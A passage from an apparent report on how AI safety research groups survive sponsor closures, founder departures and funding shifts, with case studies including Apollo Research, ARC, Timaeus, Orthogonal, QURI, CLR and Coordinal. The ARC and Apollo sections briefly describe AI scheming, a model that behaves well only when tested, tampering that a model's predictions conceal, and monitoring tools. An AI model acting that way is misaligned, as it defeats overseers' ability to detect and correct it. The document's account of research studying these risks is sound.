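|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $75,031 | $14,507 | $60,545 |
| 2023 | $2,104,518 | $527,410 | $1,659,711 |
| 2024 | $4,240,415 | $2,672,983 | $3,359,896 |

These figures, from Grantable's *Ashgro Inc*, include the grants that Ashgro receives for its projects. If Ashgro charged its usual fees on all of its 2024 revenue, it would have had about $212,000 to $424,000 for its own work, so it is a small organization itself. Its president, Jason Hepburn, reported working 40 hours a week without pay in 2024, which shows that a sponsor, like a research group, can depend on one person's generosity.

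Intellispect's *Ashgro Inc* reproduces the 2023 filing, which names several alignment projects, including Timaeus and Orthogonal. The filing also lists a program that subsidized mental health care for AI safety researchers. Participants considered the program a success, but it ended when its money ran out. Ashgro could keep its accounts in order but had no duty to replace the funder.

Clients seem to value the help. On Ashgro's home page, *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus praises its knowledge of nonprofit operations, and the coordinator of AISafety.info credits it with working out how to pay a global team. Ashgro chose these testimonials, but they match the work it advertises.

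Convergence Analysis offers much the same administration, but only to "a handful of external teams". Unlike Ashgro, it also does its own research on AI safety and governance, so its staff might be better able to judge whether someone could take over a sponsored project, at least in subjects close to their own. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is better known for helping university research groups, which already have an employer and often several senior academics. It sometimes works with the other sponsors. In 2024, for example, Ashgro gave it $10,320 for researchers who had finished MATS.

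### Apollo Research leaves its sponsor

*Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023) introduced a team that wanted to detect deception in AI models. Apollo Research was then a sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit that does research and runs other groups' operations. The team planned to leave within 6 to 12 months. It had enough money to begin but needed another $1.4 million for its first year.

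Rethink Priorities had five full-time staff working on operations for such projects in 2023. It reported sponsoring seven that year, including QURI and the research group Epoch. Chris Akin, Apollo's chief operating officer, later said in Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* that this support had let Apollo launch far more quickly than it could have alone. Epoch's director estimated that the same team had saved his group hundreds of hours.

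Apollo stayed much longer than it had planned. Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results* still listed Apollo among nine projects that the sponsor supported, and that year Apollo Research told donors that their money would legally go to Rethink Priorities. In January 2026, almost 32 months after the launch, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. It had mentioned this possibility at the start, along with its worry that commercial incentives might conflict with safety.

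Apollo said it made the change partly because demand for its work was growing, and it thought it would struggle to meet that demand as a nonprofit. It had also raised money from investors, and a project inside a charity can't sell shares in itself to do that. Philanthropy still pays for part of its research and governance work.

When Apollo left, its intellectual property belonged to the nonprofit side, and a charity can't simply give valuable assets to a private company. Apollo hired an outside firm to value what it wanted to take, then bought it at that price. As of January, it had not decided what to do with the nonprofit entity, but it planned to spend the remaining money on related work, such as building the field of AI evaluation. A researcher who expects to start a company should therefore ask about ownership before signing a sponsorship agreement.

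Leaving its sponsor gave Apollo a board that could concentrate on Apollo. The new company's board has three seats. One is for a director who is independent of Apollo and its funders and is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, was the first to hold that seat. Apollo plans to add a second such seat if the board grows to six.

Hobbhahn has led the organization throughout. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists him as chief executive, with Akin still running operations and Alexander Meinke as head of research. In September 2026, Apollo published an account of Hobbhahn's testimony to the US Senate on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

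The research has changed more than the leadership. Apollo's first agenda consisted of behavioral tests for deception and interpretability methods that might reveal it inside a model. Apollo hoped to combine the two eventually. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists its first priority as understanding whether and how scheming will arise in future models. Testing current models comes second, because the results can't show what the next generation will do. Apollo also sells a tool for monitoring AI coding agents and advises governments. In autumn 2026 it was arguing that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies with about the same access as employees.

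Much of Apollo's interpretability research continued elsewhere because Lee Sharkey, a co-founder and former chief strategy officer, took it with him. In January 2025, according to his profile page, *Lee Sharkey*, Apollo published his work on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a neural network into simpler parts with identifiable jobs. He has since joined Goodfire, an interpretability company, where his team has developed two further versions of the method, as MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq* describes.

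Apollo is good evidence that a sponsor can help a project start quickly and later become independent, but weaker evidence about one-person agendas. Apollo called its first team "unusually large", and many of its members had worked together before. It also attracted large grants, including $2,178,700 for general support from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Hobbhahn never left, so Rethink Priorities never had to replace him.

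Vanessa Kosoy's group has taken a similar step on a smaller scale. It worked within ALTER, an organization in Israel that was itself one of Ashgro's projects. In mid-2025 ALTER (2025) reported that the group had become a separate organization with new funding, while ALTER continued to provide some administrative help. One of Kosoy's colleagues had presented a paper at a leading conference on learning theory, so Kosoy was no longer the only person publishing on the agenda, but she too moved to the new organization.

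### When the sponsor closes

If a sponsor closes, it can interrupt a project even when the project's leader and funders want to continue. In February 2024, the Open Collective Foundation told more than 600 projects that it would dissolve at the end of the year. Most were community groups and charitable projects, but they depended on their sponsor in the same way that sponsored alignment projects do.

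Projects sponsored by Open Collective Foundation had about two weeks until the March 15 deadline for receiving donations. They could employ people until June 30, according to Open Collective, which ran the online platform that the foundation used. Each project had to spend its money and close, spend it and move to a new sponsor, or transfer itself and its money to another charity. Open Collective Foundation (2024) reported that it ended its sponsorship program on September 30 and by October had one employee, who was handling the remaining paperwork.

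The deadlines could hurt even a project with plenty of money. A group that had $100,000 at the end of February and spent $12,500 a month could have paid its staff until the end of October, but under the foundation's timetable it had four months to find them another employer. The new sponsor would have had to assess the project, sign an agreement and set up payroll, and the group could not collect donations through the old sponsor in the meantime.

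Projects had more time at Propel Nonprofits, another American sponsor that decided to stop sponsoring projects. In *Programmatic Update*, Hernandez promised that staff would spend a year helping each project find a new sponsor, become an independent charity or finish its work. The program was to remain active until March 31, 2026. A year is long enough to apply for tax-exempt status and renegotiate grants, though a small group would lose research time doing both.

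Effective Ventures housed several of the main effective altruism organizations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. It received money from FTX before the exchange collapsed, and later paid $26.8 million to settle the bankruptcy estate's claims. It then decided to turn all its projects into independent organizations, according to *EV updates*. Projects inside one legal entity share its liabilities, so a problem with one donor can affect all of them.

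This withdrawal was much gentler than the Open Collective Foundation's. A commenter on *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to "intelligence" and "value alignment"* thanked the sponsor's staff for helping Giving What We Can set up sound governance and operations before it left. But the separation was slow, and the Centre for Effective Altruism was still part of Effective Ventures when it reviewed 2025. It admitted in *Building sustainable momentum* that leaving had taken longer than planned. A large organization with its own operations staff could cope with the delay more easily than a two-person research group.

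Moving to another sponsor doesn't permanently remove the risk. When Rethink Charity ended its sponsorship program in 2022, it said Effective Ventures' operations team and Rethink Priorities now offered similar services. A project that chose Effective Ventures would later have had to move again. Leads can prepare by keeping copies of their contracts and grant terms and agreeing in advance how much notice a sponsor must give.

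### Who would replace the research lead

A Model A sponsor has the legal power to hire a new lead and could advertise the job the day after a resignation. But that helps little unless someone at the sponsor can tell which applicants understand the research.

Ashgro's job advertisement for an operations associate described daily work ranging from uploading invoices and reviewing expenses to working out why a set of grants hadn't arrived. Knowledge of AI safety was welcome but not required. That is sensible for the job, but someone hired for it would need outside advice to choose the next leader of Kosoy's agenda, which even an experienced grantmaker found hard to assess.

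The fee also leaves little money to search for a successor. If an hour of staff time costs a sponsor $50, the fee on a $150,000 project pays for 150 to 300 hours, which have to cover a year's payroll, accounting and compliance. Reading applications, interviewing candidates and consulting experts could easily take another 100 hours. A funder would probably have to pay for this separately or find the successor itself.

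A sponsor with a broader role might be able to replace a departed research lead. Rethink Priorities incubates and launches its own projects as well as sponsoring other people's, so it presumably has some experience choosing leaders. It is uncertain whether any sponsor has actually replaced a research lead.

A sponsor can more reliably offer time. Suppose a one-year project has $135,000 after fees and spends $7,000 a month on its lead and $4,250 on a research assistant. If the lead leaves halfway through, $67,500 remains. With the funder's consent, the sponsor could use it to employ the assistant for almost 16 months. The assistant could finish a paper, organize the code and perhaps help look for a new lead. But this would preserve the assistant's job more than the research agenda, unless the assistant also knows which question to study next.

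The sponsorship agreement can make a handover easier. Social Impact Commons' *'Model A' Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement Template* (2023) is for sponsors dealing with an unincorporated group or coalition. Under such an agreement, the remaining members could propose a new lead if the founder left, whereas a sponsor that had dealt only with the founder might not know whom to ask. Two or three researchers on an alignment project could form such a group without founding a charity, but they would have to know the work well.

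Orthogonal tried to bring in such people while it was with Ashgro. Tamsin Leake, who had lived on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, founded Orthogonal to work on the mathematical theory of alignment. According to Ashgro's 2023 filing, Orthogonal ran a fellowship with three fellows and three mentors, partly to find people who could join its research long term. It also brought eight people together for about two weeks to see how well they worked in person. Ashgro could hold the money and handle the paperwork for both programs, but Leake and the other researchers had to do the teaching.

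## Whether the research went on when founders left

The most useful cases for testing whether other people continue an agenda after its founder stops are organizations that were set up to pursue one or two people's ideas and that a founder later left. Few groups qualify. The Alignment Research Center, Timaeus and Orthogonal all grew out of one or two people's ideas, but only the Alignment Research Center's founder clearly left the work to others. QURI's founder left in 2026, although QURI made forecasting tools and was only loosely connected to alignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which changed directors in 2025, serves as a contrast because it has pursued several lines of research with a larger team.

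### The Alignment Research Center without Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, after leading alignment research at OpenAI. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The US Department of Commerce said he would design and conduct tests of the most advanced AI models. Jacob Hilton, who had already worked with him at ARC, led the organization while he was away.

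ARC first became known for the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visiting physicist's account, illustrates it with a model that predicts what a bank's security cameras will show. If a burglar tampers with a camera, the predicted footage may look normal even though the model's internal calculations reflect the break-in. ARC wanted a way to get that information out of the model. One idea, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection, was to explain why the model's predictions are accurate on ordinary days, then flag any prediction that looks fine for a different reason, such as a tampered camera.

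Both ideas require a way to explain a network's behavior from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. In 2025, while Christiano was in government, ARC reorganized its research around a narrower version of that task. The new goal was to estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computing. ARC calls the belief that this is always possible the "matching sampling principle".

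The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* defines the target precisely. For a chosen tolerance ε, the estimate's squared error must be at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, and the estimate must take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network. If ε is 0.01, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs. It also receives an explanation of the network's structure, which can't be much longer than the list of weights. Since that explanation could simply contain the answer, the full version of the principle requires accurate answers to many randomly chosen questions about the network.

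The estimator must also work by deduction, which ARC can illustrate but has not managed to define formally. Suppose a network takes *n* yes-or-no inputs, a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs that someone tries. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. ARC's estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because the network's structure gives no reason to think the untested inputs resemble the tested ones. This seemingly perverse answer makes sense for a model that behaves well whenever it is being tested, because good results on 100 tests then reveal little about the other inputs.

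Deduction could also reveal failures too rare to find by random testing. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and finding one example by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could test each separately in only about three million runs.

ARC has made the most progress with untrained networks that have random weights. Its main method, cumulant propagation, follows a distribution of inputs through the network one layer at a time. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution's shape. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution is from a normal one. When a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, simple algebra gives the new cumulants. In many networks, the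 layer then replaces negative numbers with zero. The algorithm approximates how this changes the cumulants and passes the result to the next layer.

For a single neuron with a standard normal input, the calculation gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, without any testing. Averaging the outputs for 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. A real network has many layers of interacting neurons, so the approximation errors build up.

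In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested the method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. It beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. They also proved that the advantage grows in proportion to the network's width, given a fixed number of layers, certain activation functions and a strict enough error target.

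The method does worse on deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* is the width and *K* is the highest order of cumulant the algorithm tracks. If *K* is 2, going from 4 to 32 layers at the same width would raise this limit 64-fold.

Trained networks are harder still. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, says that matching sampling on most of the larger ones would be a major breakthrough. One of those larger models has 432 parameters, while leading AI models may have trillions.

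### How much of ARC's agenda survived

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) remained the same entity throughout and kept paying researchers, though not always the same ones. An early entry on the AI Alignment Forum lists Christiano, Hilton and Mark Xu as its researchers. In September 2026, ARC listed five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. That list did not include Xu or Eric Neyman, who had explained the matching sampling principle to the public less than a year before.

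The agenda is harder to judge. The 2026 paper has four joint first authors, none of whom appears in that early entry, so newcomers had learned enough to do much of the research. But Christiano is one of the paper's two senior authors, and cumulant propagation comes from an appendix to a paper he led in 2022. The 2025 reorganization is better evidence of what ARC could do without him. Neyman thought ARC had made faster progress that year than at any time since he first interned there in 2022. Neyman was not neutral, and Christiano may still have advised his former colleagues, but someone other than the founder was deciding what to work on.

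Hilton had his own view of how ARC should choose problems. He wanted it to avoid getting too attached to intuitions about good explanations that nobody could connect to a use, and to look for concrete cases that would quickly strengthen those intuitions or rule them out. He also favored work, such as estimating the probability of rare outputs, that didn't depend on one particular form of explanation. ARC's shift to beating sampling fits this advice well, and a successor who only carried out the founder's plan would probably not have made it.

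The change also made the research easier to teach. The visiting physicist had struggled to imagine experiments on eliciting latent knowledge. When the physicist visited the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for two weeks in late 2025, ARC offered small problems that suited someone trained in statistical physics, and the physicist enjoyed them enough to want to continue. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer calls this kind of work "extremely parallelizable". One academic could extend the method to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, while another studied Turing machines.

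Other parts of the agenda would be much harder for a stranger to continue. Winer says he can't begin to explain how mechanistic anomaly detection would work, and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic about it, but it is mostly on hold. He thinks the question ARC has neglected most is what behavior its tools should reward. To work on it productively, someone would need a strong grasp of ARC's methods and a decent understanding of the wider field, and he knows few people who have both. Even the problem of handling real-world data currently requires too much background for ARC to give it to outsiders, though he expects ARC could separate out some manageable pieces.

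ARC's agenda survived in the sense that people are still trying to answer its original question. Its researchers still want to explain a network's behavior well enough to catch dangers that ordinary tests would miss. But they narrowed the work to the part that other people could learn, and connecting that part to a safe AI system still depends on very few people. If ARC lost them, outside mathematicians might keep estimating the outputs of random networks for years without getting any closer to alignment.

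An open contest shows how far outsiders can get. ARC and AIcrowd, which hosts machine learning competitions, gave participants the weights of random networks and asked them to estimate each neuron's average output within a fixed computing budget. Newcomers received working code to start from and could use language models without limit. Of the $100,000 in planned prizes, $80,000 was for the best scores and $20,000 for the submission that most advanced ARC's research.

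*A technique census of Phase 1* cites one participant in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all without a public explanation. Each team could submit up to 50 times a day, so these numbers don't show that hundreds of people took up the agenda. The census attributes the secrecy to the prizes, because competitors for the best score gain nothing by publishing their methods. One clearly explained method may do more to keep the research going than a hundred better scores. The second phase is open until October 17, 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

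By July 2026, Christiano was ARC's executive director again, with Hilton as vice president of research. The period without Christiano lasted a little over two years, too short to show whether ARC could have raised money and kept good researchers indefinitely. Christiano expected the staff to grow quickly and gave ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before highly capable AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also thought that if the approach was going to fail, ARC had a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

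Christiano is again dividing his attention between ARC and other work. He still advises the US government, and in September 2026 he joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. ARC's staff have some practice at running the research without him and may need to do so again.

### Timaeus and singular learning theory

Timaeus's agenda, developmental interpretability, starts from mathematics that someone else published. Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, developed singular learning theory for statistics long before Timaeus existed. It explains why some networks that fit their training data equally well are in effect simpler than others. The central formula is:

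*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and *L* is the average error per example for the best weights in some region of possible weights. The free energy *F* is a score for that region. An ideal Bayesian learner weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it explains the data, and favors the region with the lowest *F*.

The learning coefficient, *λ*, measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the error low. Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, and its excess error is *w*². The range of weights with an excess error below some small number *e* is proportional to *e*^(1/2), so *λ* is 1/2. If the excess error is *w*⁴, the range is proportional to *e*^(1/4), and *λ* is 1/4. Making *e* 10,000 times smaller shrinks the range 100-fold in the first case but only tenfold in the second. A low *λ* therefore means many nearby weights work almost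 equally well, which makes the solution simpler in the theory's sense.

The formula predicts that a learner will switch from simple solutions to more accurate ones as it sees more data. For example, a simple solution might have an error of 0.30 and a *λ* of 100, and a more complex one an error of 0.29 and a *λ* of 200. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 3,900 and 4,700, so the formula favors the simple solution. With a million, they are about 301,000 and 293,000, so it favors the complex one. The switch comes at about 117,000 examples.

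Researchers in developmental interpretability look for similar switches in real networks. They save copies of a network during training and estimate *λ* for each. To do this, they make many small random changes to the weights, keeping them close to their original values, and measure how much the average error rises. A sudden change in *λ* may mark when the network learned a new skill, and researchers can then look for the structure behind it. They hope to notice dangerous abilities or goals as they form.

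The main doubt is whether the theory applies to the models companies train. The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner with plenty of data, but companies use gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps and may settle on different solutions. Experiments can show that changes in *λ* often coincide with new skills, but it would take much more to show that no dangerous change could happen without a change in *λ*.

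Someone who never worked with the founders could continue much of this research if they knew the mathematics. The theory is in textbooks, Timaeus has released code for estimating *λ*, and anyone with a small network can repeat the basic experiment. In one sense the mathematics has already been passed on, because Watanabe's readers applied it to alignment without him running their research. But deciding which changes in *λ* matter for safety takes judgment that can't be learned from the textbooks.

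Papers by people outside Timaeus are the best early sign that the agenda could outlast its founders. In one clear example, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo Research used the theory's ideas in 2024 to look for structure inside networks. Liam Carroll's work at Gradient Institute counts only partly, since Timaeus helps pay for his position. More papers would be weak evidence of this if Timaeus had paid or supervised most of their authors.

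Timaeus's founders have not abandoned the agenda, although Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden have moved to Resolution with some of their colleagues. The move separates the research from its first organization but not from the people who started it, so it does not show whether the research would continue without them. That will become clear if they leave Resolution or if Resolution gives them other problems to work on.

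### Orthogonal and QACI

Tamsin Leake's main proposal at Orthogonal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), would take a stranger longer to accept. Leake wanted to give an AI system a goal written entirely in mathematics, which it would pursue however capable it became, whereas most alignment research tries to train good behavior into AI systems by example. Nobody can write down human values directly, so the mathematics would point to a person and define what that person would conclude after thinking for a very long time.

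The proposal works roughly as follows:

1. A researcher's computer produces a large random file, the "question". The researcher spends a fixed period, perhaps a day, working on a reply and saves it as a second file, the "answer".
2. A formal definition considers every possible world that a computer program could describe, gives simpler programs more weight, and locates the two files in each world.
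3. In each of these worlds, the definition replaces the original question with a different one and works out which answer the researcher would have saved. This gives a mathematical function from any question to an answer.
4. Each answer can contain notes for the next question, so a long chain of imagined days can stand in for years of careful thought.
5. At the end of the chain, the researcher supplies a way to score possible actions. The AI system, which can't compute the result exactly, chooses whatever action it expects to score best.

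The design is attractive partly because the original file and the person who answered it are in the past. A system can gain nothing by flattering or deceiving people today, because that wouldn't change what the researcher would have written.

But each step raises hard problems. The definition could pick out the wrong object as the file, such as a copy somebody planted to influence the answer. The researcher might make a mistake in the long chain of imagined days, with nobody to correct it. And current AI companies don't know how to build a system that reliably pursues a goal written in mathematics, so even a perfect definition couldn't be used until someone invented a way to do that.

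Leake published the idea openly, including a formal version, but that helps a successor less than it would at ARC. A newcomer to ARC's contest can run a program and learn within minutes whether a new method beats the old one. Someone who changes a step of QACI can check the mathematics, but must rely on argument to judge whether the change made the goal safer. Two capable people might disagree about this for months, and without Leake it would be unclear whose version was still QACI.

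Julia Persson worked with Leake on the formal version, and others joined through Orthogonal's fellowship, but all of this happened while Leake was leading the work. It is uncertain whether Orthogonal still employs anyone or whether an independent group has taken up QACI. So far, the case shows only that a founder can attract collaborators to an unusual agenda.

### QURI after Ozzie Gooen

Ozzie Gooen started QURI, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, in 2019 to build software for researchers who make uncertain estimates. Its best-known tools are Guesstimate, a spreadsheet that accepts ranges as well as single numbers, and Squiggle, a programming language for the same purpose. Someone planning a conference could enter 80 to 150 attendees at a cost of $200 to $400 each. The software turns both ranges into probability distributions, multiplies thousands of pairs of values drawn from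 them, and shows how likely various total costs are.

QURI also published more than 90 posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and advised other organizations. At different times it had separate full-time staff for research and for software, but Gooen did most of the work in its last year. In 2026 he accepted an offer to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He had felt short of money for computing, had grown more worried that advanced AI might arrive soon, and decided he could do more good there.

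QURI stopped its research and new software development when Gooen left. The organization still exists, with Gooen as president of its board, a couple of part-time contractors, and no full-time staff. It has enough committed money to keep Guesstimate and Squiggle's website running for at least four years. Two older tools, which had not worked for some time, will close.

One reader offered to take over QURI and hoped for about $1 million over two years. The reader planned to do less estimation, move toward ranking and clustering, and turn successful projects into independent organizations. Gooen discouraged doing this inside QURI, saying it "doesn't really have much to take over, especially for research". He saw the point of inheriting the software, but thought a new organization might suit the other plans just as well. He also warned that raising even much smaller sums had been hard.

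Gooen's answer shows that after seven years, QURI's board, known name, fiscal sponsor and satisfied users did not give a new research director much to start from. The offer also shows that a willing successor may not want to continue the agenda, since this one planned to change most of it.

QURI might have ended differently if Gooen had left while it still employed a researcher. But he also had good reasons not to replace himself, because language models were changing how people make estimates and several funders had lost interest in forecasting. Keeping the useful tools running at low cost and closing the rest may have been the right decision, even though it did not keep the research agenda going.

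### A new director at the Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on an enormous scale, and particularly how to prevent destructive conflict between AI systems. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor replaced him, Cook as managing director and Taylor as research director. Taylor left in August. Cook stayed, and Niels Warncke took charge of the experimental research.

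The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) kept publishing despite losing two leaders in eight months. Its researchers contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it act maliciously in unrelated situations. They also led work on inoculation prompting, in which researchers explicitly ask for the bad behavior during training so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. OpenAI and Anthropic both did further work on these subjects, so that part of CLR's research would almost certainly continue if CLR closed.

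Fewer people work on CLR's research into how AI systems should bargain. The staff drafted policies to propose to AI companies and wrote up earlier internal research for collaborators elsewhere. Those write-ups would also help a successor learn what previous staff had found. Much of CLR's research on when to intervene is still private, though, and CLR wanted to hire one more person "to ensure continuity in this area".

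The departures hurt community building most. CLR kept its essential activities but postponed much of the rest, and planned to hire a coordinator in 2026. It also ran its annual summer fellowship and recruited a new researcher, Daniel Tan, from it. The fellowship gave the new leaders a supply of people who had already spent a summer on CLR's questions, while QURI had no such supply when Gooen left.

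Clifton was CLR's director but not the sole originator of its research, so his departure is weak evidence about whether a personal agenda can survive after its originator leaves. The case does suggest that a group with several experienced researchers can replace a director without stopping work.

### What the surviving agendas had in common

| Organization | Who left | Entity continuity | Staff continuity | Agenda continuity |
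|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Founder, from 2024 until his return by July 2026 | Yes | Yes, with turnover | Mostly, with a narrower focus |
| Timaeus | Founders moved to Resolution with colleagues | Uncertain | Some staff now at Resolution | Not yet tested |
| Orthogonal | Nobody known to have left | Uncertain | Uncertain | Not yet tested |
| QURI | Founder, in 2026 | Yes | No full-time staff | No, only software maintenance |
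| CLR | Director, then research director, in 2025 | Yes | Yes, with turnover | Partly, with new priorities |

Only ARC, QURI and CLR have had to work without their leader. All three had a legal home when the leader left, so having one can't explain why research continued at ARC and CLR but stopped at QURI. A legal home may still be necessary, because ARC's remaining researchers needed someone to pay them for two years, which personal grants in Christiano's name could not have done.

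Open code and outside users don't explain the difference either. Users help an agenda continue only if they want to answer its questions themselves, as the AI companies did with emergent misalignment. QURI arguably had more everyday users than ARC, and they are a good reason to keep its software running, but someone who uses Guesstimate to plan a budget has no need to continue Gooen's research.

Published methods seem more important. In 2026, ARC's researchers could build on a technique from a 2022 appendix, and Timaeus could start from Watanabe's theory. But Leake published her method too, and QACI has no clear successor. A published method probably helps most when a newcomer can tell whether a change improved it. Newcomers can tell this from ARC's error measurements and, to some extent, from Timaeus's experiments.

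The clearest difference between the groups is that ARC and CLR still had paid researchers who were used to choosing problems, while QURI had only its founder left. This also helps explain the publications. ARC's 2022 appendix had been public for years, but it became a working algorithm because ARC paid several people to work on it for a long time.

With only three departures, almost any explanation could fit by luck. If a feature had nothing to do with survival and each organization had an even chance of having it, it would match all three outcomes one time in eight. Among four such features, the chance of at least one perfect match is 41 percent. The explanation that experienced colleagues kept the research going is plausible for other reasons, but these cases add only a little support.

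The sample also leans toward groups that people know about. ARC's famous founder could attract strong researchers, and his reputation may have reassured funders while he was away. CLR and QURI published accounts of their changes. An independent researcher who founded a two-person group, ran out of money and took another job might never have announced it, and a few such cases would make the record look much worse.

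Some of the London startups could provide a better test. Live Theory has several researchers but little money, while Anchor Research began with a fiscal sponsor and one named researcher. If both founders left and only Live Theory's research continued, that would be good evidence that colleagues who can choose the next problem matter more than a legal home.

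## How funding and legal form changed the research

An organization can also lose its research agenda while its founder is still in charge. A founder who runs short of money may keep the organization going by dropping its original question and taking whatever work somebody will pay for. Coordinal Research, which came out of Catalyze's London pilot, tried several plans to raise money and then stopped. Leap Labs, which began with interpretability for AI safety, found investors for something it had first called a side quest.

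### Coordinal Research from 2024 to 2026

Ronak Mehta finished a term at MATS in autumn 2024 and quit his job as a machine learning engineer because it had little to do with AI safety. For his application to Catalyze, he scored possible projects against each other and arrived at one he hadn't considered, software that automates safety research. A researcher would name a published result and a change to make to it. The software would set up a computer, write the code, run the experiments and return a report and a record that a person could check. Mehta expected AI to speed up research on more capable AI whatever he did, and he wanted safety researchers to have the same help early.

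His first partnership from the program ended in late January 2025. He then joined Jacques Thibodeau, another founder in the cohort, who had been working on a similar idea for years. A personal grant had already funded part of this agenda. According to Bergal and colleagues, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Thibodeau $22,000 in June 2022 for three months of work on a dataset and a tool to speed up alignment research.

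In spring 2025 Coordinal Research asked donors to support it as a nonprofit. It had prototypes of two tools, one that helped a researcher turn an idea into a detailed plan and one that carried out the plan for about $100 per research task. The founders were confident they could persuade larger funders within three months. They listed four likely reasons for failure: AI models might not be good enough yet, computing might cost too much, researchers might not adopt the tools, and the tools might help people build more dangerous AI. The founders later split up and AI companies released similar tools, two risks that were not on the list.

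The founders spent much of the first half of 2025 applying to ARIA (a British government research agency), Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Foresight Institute, but none of these applications led to a grant. Thibodeau, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as jacquesthibs, reported that the proposal had received its first $10,000 on Manifund, a nonprofit that helps donors fund such projects, and that the Long-Term Future Fund had rejected their application. The founders had applied to the fund as a company, and it told them that "we can't fund for-profits". They had told the fund two weeks earlier that they were becoming a nonprofit, but this was too late and they would have to apply again. The same fund had helped start Leap, also a company, in 2023. It may have tightened its rule since then or treated Leap's money as a grant to the founder.

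In April, someone at a shared workspace put Mehta back in touch with a donor who had turned down both founders' pitches at the end of the incubator. Mehta spent three hours writing one email, and the donor agreed to invest. Coordinal raised $125,000 through a SAFE.

Under a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, an investor gives a company money now and receives shares when the company next sells stock at a set price. Until then, the company pays no interest and has no repayment date. Coordinal's SAFE had a "most favored nation" clause, which lets the investor switch to any better terms the company later offers someone else. If Coordinal had gone on to sell shares at a price that valued it at $5 million, the $125,000 would have bought about 2.5 percent of it. If it had meanwhile offered another investor a SAFE that capped the valuation at $2.5 million, the first investor could have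 claimed the same cap and received about 5 percent. A SAFE normally carries no vote, so its holder can't order the founders to change their research, but the founders still face pressure because they have to attract the next investors.

Catalyze Impact reported a smaller sum than Mehta did, $110,000 from members of its donor group, and called Coordinal a nonprofit. Mehta says a few other people also helped with the investment, so his total may include money from outside the group. Coordinal's legal form was still undecided when the donor agreed to pay. In *What makes an AI startup net positive for safety*, Thibodeau wrote that Coordinal had been moving toward becoming a nonprofit for two months, but he still wondered whether a company could bring more money into AI safety. Mehta eventually tired of the question and spent a day registering a Delaware company, which he and Thibodeau owned equally.

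By August, each founder was building his own product. Thibodeau worked on extensions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while Mehta continued with automated research. In September they joined a startup accelerator and began a third product, for overseeing AI agents, because they thought a company could sell it. They split up in October. Mehta found another co-founder in November and split with him in late January 2026. Mehta thinks both splits were right and should have happened sooner.

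Mehta then made a last attempt to prove that the original idea worked, using RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks from the evaluation group METR. A score of 0 matches the starting code and a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. In a month, he spent about $30,000 on computing and raised his system's average from 0.55 to 1.62. Much of that average came from the only three tasks on which the system scored well above the reference solution. If it had averaged exactly 1 on the other four, it would have averaged about 2.5 on those three. He also built a website where anyone could start a research project, but the friend he showed it to couldn't work out how to use it.

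Mehta was exhausted and decided to continue only if someone paid for the work. Coefficient Giving had been talking to him since December and was interested in automatic replication of research results, so he asked for $1 million to work on that for a year, including a quarter for computing. The funder declined in April, citing his lack of research experience. Coordinal still exists as a company, and so do the SAFE and the code, but Mehta now does contract work instead.

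### Why Coordinal stopped

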